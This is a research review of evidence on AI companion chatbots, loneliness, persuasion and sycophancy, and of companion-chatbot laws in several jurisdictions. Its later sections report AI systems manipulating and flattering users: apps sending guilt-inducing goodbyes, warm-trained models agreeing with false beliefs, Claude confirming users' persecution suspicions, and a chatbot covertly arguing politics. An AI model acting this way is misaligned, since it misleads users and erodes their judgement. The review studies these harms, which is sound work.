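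In a linked study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million real conversations. Most of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode rarely showed signs such as affection or seeking support. Only the top tenth showed these signs regularly, and a few users showed them in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues also broke down the 28-day trial by amount of use. The clear falls in socialising and rises in dependence were again among the heaviest users, so an average across all users could hide the people a regulator would most want to protect.

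### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people use chatbots?

Fang and colleagues randomised the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Suppose a woman's partner leaves her in the second week of the trial. She becomes lonelier and starts talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a night instead of five. By the end of the month she is among the heaviest and loneliest users, even if every conversation made her feel a little better. The researchers adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but that does not account for her later loneliness because she wasn't lonely then.

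Some evidence suggests that people who use chatbots for companionship are a self-selected group. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research in which people with smaller offline networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and this use was associated with lower well-being.

The week-long loneliness study also points towards self-selection. De Freitas and colleagues told people to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, almost three times the average in the 28-day trial, and those people felt better after each session. In the 28-day trial, people who chose to talk that long tended to end up worse off. Self-selection would produce this contrast, but the two studies also differed in length and used different chatbots, and De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness straight after each conversation.

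The chatbot could also have caused both findings. Someone might feel better after talking to it each evening, call friends less often as a result, and be lonelier after a few months.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of displacement among Character.AI users. The researchers surveyed 1,182 people, and 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. All three were measured in the same survey, so the results cannot show which came first. Involvement at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later involvement.

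### Trials that rule out self-selection

To rule out self-selection, researchers have to let chance decide who uses a chatbot, how it behaves, or who gives it up.

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to warm or cold versions of a chatbot. After four weeks, the groups did not differ in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05. Loneliness and social connection did not clearly differ either. These estimates are precise enough to rule out all but small average effects over a month. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the model only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

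*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared using a companion chatbot with playing word games among 183 participants over 21 days. On average, the chatbot made no significant difference to their social health or relationships. But with roughly 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

The strongest evidence that chatbots can increase loneliness comes from an experiment in which people stopped using them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also saw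 more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. General well-being and time spent working did not change.

Of these people, 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so most were not looking for company. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas during the break. An assistant can apparently replace human contact without anyone becoming attached to it, and a risk class based on relationships would not address that.

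The study also gives a reason to doubt that heavy use itself causes loneliness. If it did, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping, but the benefit did not depend on how much time people had spent each day. People who had held their accounts longer did benefit more.

The effect is small, and participants knew what the researchers had asked them to give up, so some may have made an effort to see people. Dropout could also have biased the result, since 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did. The researchers got similar results after correcting for this.

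### Chatbots that treat people

The evidence of lasting benefit is better for chatbots that researchers designed as treatment. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, in *NEJM AI*. The 210 participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it.

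Participants rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. Therapeutic alliance means the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals. In ordinary psychotherapy, patients with a stronger alliance tend to have better results, so the bond may have been part of how Therabot helped. The trial could not test this because it compared Therabot with a waiting list, which provides no exercises, attention or expectation of improvement, and any of these could have made the difference. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be in danger, a safeguard that companion apps do not normally offer.

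*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised study of the Flourish app among American college students. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises what appears to be the same study, and reports that students with the app had better emotional and general well-being than those without it. Flourish has a friendly persona called Sunnie, but it also steers people towards short exercises and coping strategies, so companionship may not be the only source of the benefit.

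Results for older people are inconclusive. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 participants and found no significant effect on loneliness, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* cites a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker became less lonely over two months. This could also be because people who were already doing better may have used the speaker more.

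The most striking claim of benefit comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published by Maples and colleagues in 2024. The students were lonelier than students usually are but felt well supported, and 3% of them, about 30 people, said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. It would be wrong to dismiss their accounts.

Still, the survey cannot show that Replika saved them. It had no comparison group, and students whom Replika had harmed may have stopped using it and never seen the survey. De Freitas and colleagues raise the problem of self-selection in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. As with the lawsuits, nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot.

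### Can a bond be a hazard if it also helps?

A bond with a chatbot could be a hazard in the safety engineering sense, which covers anything that could cause harm, even if it is also useful. Opioid painkillers, for example, relieve pain but can also cause dependence, and regulators control them without denying that they work.

One reason to treat attachment as a hazard is that accepting emotional support from a chatbot can change where people look for support next. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time, even when they had not chosen the AI the first time. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that such a shift can begin with routine use, because an AI is always available and friends are not. If so, AI support that helps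 in the moment could gradually replace support from people.

However, attachment is not harmful in itself. People grieve for their pets, but few people consider pet ownership a public health problem. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey of chatbot users in which attachment was associated with higher well-being but also with a less clear sense of self. A rule that counted every attachment as harm could also discourage developers from making chatbots warm, and warmth accounts for much of the relief from loneliness.

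The evidence gives more reason to worry about how companies can use people's attachment. Luka changed its users' companions almost overnight, and several apps respond to a goodbye with messages meant to make the user feel guilty. A human therapist's patients also become attached, but professional rules limit how the therapist can use that attachment, and treatment usually works towards an end. A companion app has no planned end, and its maker often earns more the longer people stay. Companion apps also have less proven benefit to weigh against the risk. Therabot reduced symptoms over a month, while a month with Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots did not measurably improve users' health compared with the cold ones.

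### Who is most affected

In the 28-day trial, people who tended to attach strongly to others were more likely to end up lonelier. Those who trusted ChatGPT more, or who had used companion chatbots before, reported more dependence. Older participants also became more dependent than younger ones, contrary to the usual assumption that dependence is a young person's problem. Fang and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and because they examined so many traits, some of the links may be due to chance.

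Much less is known about minors. The British trial recruited only adults, and the average age in the 28-day trial was 40. *I am here for you* (2025) found that a relational style of chatbot appealed especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. That is a reason for concern, but it does not show that the chatbots harm them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examined Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers, including accounts of attachment and of chatbots replacing other people. The paper notes that researchers know little about how emotional support turns into attachment in this group. Teenagers who post about their companions are also probably more involved with them than most.

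Assigning lonely 14-year-olds to a romantic companion for six months would be hard to justify. Researchers could more easily adapt Zhao and colleagues' approach and ask teenagers who already use a companion to stop for two weeks. This would need care, because some might find the separation distressing.

Researchers do not agree on how to measure dependence on AI, even in adults. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared existing questionnaires with young adults' own accounts of relying on AI and found that they often did not match, particularly on time spent. A regulator that based a legal limit on one of these questionnaires, or on hours of use, could easily identify the wrong people as dependent.

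*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, reports that dependence on chatbots and the displacement of other relationships have been documented in some groups, but that nobody has yet measured how often chatbots cause either across a population. None of the trials described here assigned people to a commercial companion app for more than a few weeks, but the bonds that worry critics most can take a year or longer to form.

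## How far can an AI change what people believe, and does a relationship add to it?

A bond with a chatbot would be a stronger reason for regulation if it also made the chatbot more persuasive. There is little sign of this for political opinions, which a chatbot can shift in a ten-minute conversation with a stranger, mostly by supplying a lot of information. A relationship is more likely to matter for personal questions, such as whether to apologise to a partner, where a chatbot can affect people's judgement just by agreeing with them.

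### One conversation with a stranger

In most of the experiments, people rate how much they agree with a statement, talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. The persuasion effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand used conversations with AI to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they could still detect the effect two months later.

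Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people's views by 11.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, in persuasive conversations that lasted nine minutes on average across the study. An August 2024 version of the same model moved them by 8.6 points, so training can matter a lot even if the model gets no bigger. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

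The researchers also told the models to use different strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, was less persuasive than that basic instruction. This result counts against the idea that a chatbot persuades people by behaving like a friend. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

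Results for elections vary more. In experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, a conversation of roughly six minutes moved Americans' support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Brewminate reports that this was the shift among Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot, and that Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump one moved a little over two points. The average shift in Canada and Poland was ten points. The American shift may have been smaller because most Americans had probably made up their minds about both candidates long before.

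These effects are large by the standards of political campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a comparison of seven recent models with 19,145 participants, found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Debaters and fundraisers

AI is also more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI and several groups of people argue for British policies in typed conversations. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and earned more if they did well.

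| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with control (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they were still less persuasive than the AI. The gap closed only when the researchers slowed the AI to a debater's speed and cut its average message from 294 words to 55. It then made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and was as persuasive as the coached debaters, but no more so. A companion app that writes short messages, as a friend would, may therefore lack most of AI's advantage over skilled people.

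In a separate experiment, the AI and 18 professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21p and the fundraisers by 7p. However, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. Supplying information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but the worst for getting people to act, such as by signing a petition.

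Most of the effect on opinions also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on donations. But these results come from one argument with a stranger, and a companion could return to the subject every week.

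### Eight weeks with a familiar assistant

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot that people already used could covertly change their political views. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For one group, the chatbot began to argue covertly against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups kept an unmodified chatbot, but at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

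Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The estimated share of people who would vote for a basic income of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points after the open conversation and by 1 point after the covert argument, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on the original five-point scale, or about 12% of the distance from one end to the other. That is very similar to the shift of about 13 points in the British experiments. The 21-point figure is much larger because it counts people who switched sides.

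The covert chatbot had few opportunities, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. When basic income came up, the chatbot spent a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain this. Adjusting for people who never received an argument only doubles the estimate, to 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received over twice as many arguments as people with the fewest openings, but their views changed no more. Some users also seem to have noticed the attempts to persuade them, since the covert group on average rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

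### What the experiment leaves open about companions

The study is good evidence that a company can't easily change its users' politics by slipping remarks into everyday conversations. It is much weaker evidence about relationships, because Velez and colleagues did not vary how close people were to the chatbot. The covert and open arguments also differed in length and frequency, and the open argument came from a chatbot inside the survey, not from the assistant people had been using for three months. To isolate the effect of a relationship, researchers would have to present the same open argument to some people through a familiar chatbot and to others through a new one.

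The participants were not attached to the chatbot the way many companion users are. They used it partly for paid tasks such as planning trips and checking facts, and their average trust in it was 3.4 out of 5 before the covert arguments began. The views of people who trusted it shifted more than those of people who didn't (0.060 standard deviations versus 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone who regards a chatbot as a partner might give its passing remarks more weight, or forgive a bias that would put off an ordinary user.

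The topic matters too, because a slanted chatbot apparently has more effect once the user is already discussing the subject. People seldom talk about basic income, but in an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the same service, after telling the chatbot to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinions in that group moved by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of the covert campaign, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Companion users talk about their own lives every day, so a companion designed to lower a user's opinion of her friends would seldom have to wait for them to come up.

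### How much it helps to know the user

So far, personal data has made AI models only slightly more persuasive, despite a common worry that a chatbot will argue more effectively with someone who has confided in it for a year. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and sometimes nine further details such as age and political party. This added 0.43 points to the persuasion effect on average, and never more than one point. Argyle (2025) also found no evidence that tailoring messages to individuals persuaded people much more than a single generic message did.

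Both experiments gave the AI a few facts about a stranger. A user may reveal to an AI companion whom she envies and what she is ashamed of, but nobody has tested how much this would help it persuade her. However, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier positive result from Matz and colleagues, in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence on their willingness to pay or donate.

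Akbulut and colleagues' own experiment is closer to how people use companions. They asked 992 people to seek advice about their relationships from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. With all three, people felt a little closer to the chatbot after each session and became more inclined to take its advice. Neither memory nor the profile added to this closeness. In the first session, people were less receptive to advice from the two personalised versions.

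Closeness and receptiveness therefore rose together, which is consistent with a relationship adding to influence. But over the five days people also came to see the chatbot as more useful and competent, which could explain both increases.

Rapport may still help an AI persuade in other ways. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), participants joined a three-way conversation in which one AI agent argued a case and another responded. Participants changed their opinions most when an icebreaker session came first and the second agent accepted the argument.

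The clearest experimental sign that a relational manner changes beliefs comes from Kirk and colleagues' month-long British trial of warm and cold chatbots. Repeated conversations with the warm versions made people more likely to say that AI seems conscious, by 11 points out of 100, and more likely to believe that it really is, by 5 points. A single conversation had no clear effect on the belief that AI is conscious, so repetition seems to have mattered. However, this belief was about AI itself, and the warm versions claimed to have emotions, so the result doesn't show that they could have changed opinions on other subjects, such as immigration.

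### Does warmth make a chatbot less truthful?

A friendly chatbot can also mislead people without anyone instructing it to persuade them. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models on conversations whose replies they had rewritten to sound warmer. In one example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm version sympathises and agrees.

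Across four sets of questions with known answers, the warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, but it didn't change significantly when the user expressed closeness to the chatbot.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth explains the decline. They trained three models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations without changing the tone, and performance fell about as much as it did with warm replies, or more. They blame training on casual conversations that don't resemble the test questions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had tried to rule this out by training three of their models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Those models mostly kept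 their accuracy or improved, so two reasonable checks gave conflicting results.

Another of Shi and colleagues' experiments fits the original claim better. They trained models on material closer to the tests, with replies that were either warm throughout or matched in tone to the subject. All three uniformly warm models did worse than the originals and the matched-tone versions on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Llama's honesty score, for example, fell from 0.50 to 0.27 with constant warmth and to 0.42 with a matched tone. A developer may be able to limit the damage by making a chatbot warm only when someone needs comfort, but that is harder for a companion chatbot, which people expect to be warm all the time.

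How much a chatbot's persona affects its sycophancy depends on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave agreeable and disagreeable personas to 13 open models. Some, such as Llama 3.1 8B, were much more sycophantic with agreeable personas, while others hardly changed.

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent general assistants, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were also often sycophantic, though rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven of them more likely to withhold sympathy when it was appropriate.

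### Advice that always takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who consulted a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict with another person became less willing to repair it. The chatbot was less likely than a non-sycophantic one to mention the other person or their point of view. Yet people trusted it more, thought its answers were better, and were more willing to use it again.

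When a user asks about a quarrel, the chatbot mostly confirms what the user already thinks, unlike in political persuasion. Such confirmation seems to have little effect on political beliefs. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but did not increase it even when the AI was instructed to. A user's view of a quarrel may be easier to influence because the user is often unsure who was right and hears only one side from the chatbot.

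Over a longer period, sycophancy may also change where people go for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week study with a representative sample of Americans. By the end, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions. When people could choose between chatbot styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, although they did not think its advice was better.

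This suggests one way a relationship could increase influence. If agreement makes people feel understood, they may come back more often and hear more agreement. One companion user interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) turned to her companion more often because she could count on it to agree with her. Another had decided to delete hers after an exam, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything".

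People can develop this preference without a companion app. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective chatbot 3.66 for respect on average and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. Their ratings of an unmodified chatbot did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions. A company that relied on such ratings would have little reason to make its assistant more objective.

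### Anthropic's study of real conversations

Experiments can show that a chatbot is able to distort someone's judgement, but not how often this happens. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such distortion in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Automated classifiers rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that depended on the user's values.

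About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in personal conversations. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of conversations about software development.

Claude seldom invented falsehoods. More often, a user asked it to confirm a suspicion, Claude did so, and the user built on the answer. In some of the worst cases, Claude agreed that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting the user. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and later regretted it.

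The researchers examined four "amplifying factors": attachment to Claude, treating it as an authority, relying on it to function, and being vulnerable. All four were associated with a greater potential for distortion. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, attachment and treating Claude as an authority were the factors most strongly associated with users actually adopting a false belief or doing something they regretted.

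This is some of the best evidence that a relationship adds to influence, but it can't establish causation. Someone who is lonely or becoming unwell may be more likely both to fall in love with a chatbot and to believe in a conspiracy. The classifiers also rated attachment and distortion from the same text, so a single message such as "Only you understand me, and now I see that my sister is against me" could raise both ratings. Because the classifiers processed each conversation separately, they could not track how a relationship developed.

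Users' ratings were again a poor indicator of distortion. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion positively more often than average. Ratings fell when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but not when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it.

Anthropic studied its own product, and the rates could be quite different on a companion app. But most of the attached users had bonded with Claude itself, and only a minority with a character they had created. So a general assistant without a romantic persona can evidently attract the kind of attachment that was associated with more distortion.

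### Consequences for risk classes

A relational risk class would be a poor way to regulate political persuasion. A campaign's chatbot might talk to each voter once, send long messages full of claims, and keep no memory of the conversation. Such a chatbot could be among the most persuasive systems in use, yet the relational scale in *Alignment Is Not Enough* would class it as plain tool use. The AI Act's entry on influencing elections already covers it.

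Political persuasion is also relatively easy to test before launch. A developer can measure it with a conversation of about ten minutes and a control group, without waiting for a bond to form. To detect covert persuasion after launch, Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that check whether a chatbot has started to give more political answers to the same prompts. Neither method requires a regulator to decide whether the chatbot is a companion.

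If persuasion and attachment are largely separate, supporters of a relational class can't use AI's victories over debate champions as evidence that companion apps are dangerous. They would have to rely on the harms of attachment itself, such as emotional dependence, and on influence over personal beliefs and choices. A regulator should avoid combining persuasion and attachment in one score, because a persuasive campaign chatbot and a companion app that fosters attachment but persuades poorly could receive the same grade despite posing different risks.

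It is less clear how to regulate influence over personal matters. Sycophantic advice can affect people who have no long relationship with the chatbot, and general assistants give it too. That favours requiring every chatbot provider to limit sycophancy. A relational class would add to this requirement only if the same bad advice did more harm coming from a chatbot the user was attached to.

Researchers could test this with people who already use an AI companion. They could write advice on a minor disagreement, deliver it in the same words to some users through their own companion and to others through an unfamiliar chatbot, and compare how willing each group was to make peace. If the companion had more effect, regulators would have a reason to grade the relationship as well as the advice.

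## Which laws already define a class of AI by relationship?

Lawmakers began regulating companion chatbots before researchers had found out whether a bond makes a chatbot more influential. Twelve American states had passed laws on them by September 2026, and China's national rules took effect that July. Most of these laws define the chatbots they cover by how they relate to people, whatever sector they work in. But the laws usually have only two categories, companions and everything else, and they nearly always reserve stricter duties for cases where the user is a child.

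### The definitions compared

New York has two such laws. The first covers AI companions for users of any age and has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The second, S9051B, protects minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's KIDS Act, in the last row of the table, is only a proposal.

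| Rules | What brings a system in | What is excluded | Who is protected | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | Simulating a lasting relationship through memory, "emotion-based questions" and personal dialogue | Customer service, internal business use, tools mainly for efficiency, research or technical help | All users | Reminders at the start and every three hours; suicide and self-harm protocol | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
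| California's SB 243 | Being "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship | Customer service, business and productivity tools, some game characters and voice assistants | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | Disclosure if users could be misled; suicide protocol; break reminders and limits on sexual content for minors | Injured users can sue |
| New York's S9051B | "Ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" | Internal business use; single-purpose tools that cannot discuss anything else | Under-18s, and adults until they pass an age check | Ban on 12 features, including simulated emotion, flattery and memory of personal matters | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |
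| China's rules | "Sustained emotional interaction" | Customer service, work assistance, education, scientific research | All users | Reminder after two hours; alerts about dependence; crisis intervention; no obstructing users who leave | Government regulators |
| Australia's code | A companion chatbot's ability to produce sexual or self-harm material | Chatbots that cannot produce such material | Under-18s | Age checks before users can reach the material | eSafety Commissioner |
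| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Being an AI companion or "general conversational chatbot" that minors can use | Use by people whom the provider has established to be adults | Under-18s | No designs "likely to create emotional dependencies"; memory off by default; risk evaluation before launch | Authorities that supervise the AI Act |

New York's 2025 law has the most detailed test of a relationship. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* lists the three behaviours in the test: personalising the interaction to keep the user engaged, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. A system apparently has to do all three to be covered, so an app that discussed a man's divorce with him every night might fall outside the law if it always waited for him to raise the subject.

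SB 243 is harder to avoid because it depends on what a chatbot can do, so a provider could not escape it by showing that most users only ask for recipes. However, the law leaves courts to decide what counts as meeting a social need.

According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), China's rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" through text, images, audio or video, and exclude task-oriented applications. A tutoring app with an affectionate persona could fit both descriptions.

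New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bill S9051B, takes a different approach by defining almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation as a "covered AI companion", which could include general assistants. The relationship appears mainly in the list of things a chatbot must not do with a minor. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, credits the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, with noticing that unsolicited emotional questions helped define a companion in the 2025 law, and that a year later New York classed them as unsafe for children. This makes S9051B closer to a general duty on chatbot providers than to a relational risk class.

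Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* includes Australia among the places developing rules for companions. Australia's code has applied to companion chatbots since March 2026 and is mainly about content. It would do little to restrict an affectionate companion that never produced sexual or self-harm material, however attached its young users became.

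### The twelve state laws

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared the state laws in September, before Hochul signed S9051B. The New York, California and Hawaii laws were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington will take effect in 2027.

All twelve laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Ten also impose duties towards minors. The other two are Rhode Island's and New York's, though New York has since added such duties through S9051B. These duties typically require providers to take reasonable measures to block sexual content, avoid rewards that keep children talking, prevent emotional manipulation and dependence, and give parents controls.

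The laws differ most in which chatbots they cover. Most apply only to chatbots that have humanlike features and sustain a relationship across several interactions. The companion laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska require only that a chatbot "simulates human conversation and interaction", whether or not it sustains a relationship. Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots for business purposes or other narrow functions.

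These laws also differ in what they require of providers. Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This standard could be very hard to meet with a language model, since a persistent teenager can get many models to say things their developers tried to prevent. In a state that instead requires reasonable measures, a provider could defend itself by showing what it had done to prevent the harmful reply.

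California's SB 243 provides the strongest private remedy described so far by letting injured people sue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this has drawn attention because damages could be significant. New York leaves enforcement of its 2025 law to the attorney general, and penalties go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*.

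California also tightened its rules in September 2026. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that developers will have to publish annual child safety risk assessments and submit their products to independent audits. These duties are closer to those of a high-risk tier than anything in SB 243, because they require a company to examine its product before a child gets hurt.

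### What the KIDS Act would add in Europe

In its May 2026 review of the AI Act, the European Commission decided only to monitor companion chatbots. Four months later, it issued the *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which would regulate these chatbots directly when minors use them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

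Article 14 covers both AI companions and general conversational chatbots. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the distinction has little legal significance, because providers of both have the same duties. They would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, though micro and small enterprises would be exempt from monitoring. A social network or game could not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically or encourage minors to use it.

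This would be much easier to enforce against a companion than the AI Act's ban on manipulation. A regulator would not need to show significant harm, or that a child made a decision they would not otherwise have made. It would still have to show that a design was likely to create dependence, and researchers don't agree on how to measure dependence even in adults. Roeingh adds that the same design may affect a 10-year-old differently from a 17-year-old. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly cover how developers train their models, and training can itself make a chatbot agreeable and humanlike.

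The proposed EU KIDS Act would move part of the burden of proof to companies. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* describes compliance plans, independent audits and fines of up to 6% of global annual revenue, but presents the rules as applying to very large online platforms, and many companion apps are too small to qualify. Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026) describes the design duties as covering companions and chatbots generally, with supervision under the AI Act's system. The company behind a small app might then have to evaluate its own risks without an outside audit. In *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute supports putting companions and general chatbots in one framework, but wants independent verification of the protections.

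Younger children would be able to use companions only through parental tools. The proposal would generally bar under-13s from holding social media accounts but has no equivalent ban for chatbots. Galissaire (2026) questions this reliance on parents in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, using a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with AI.

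The same survey gives some reason to treat companions separately. Among teenagers who used companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they wanted, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI. Half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed. Galissaire acknowledges that unhappy teenagers may simply be more likely to seek out a companion.

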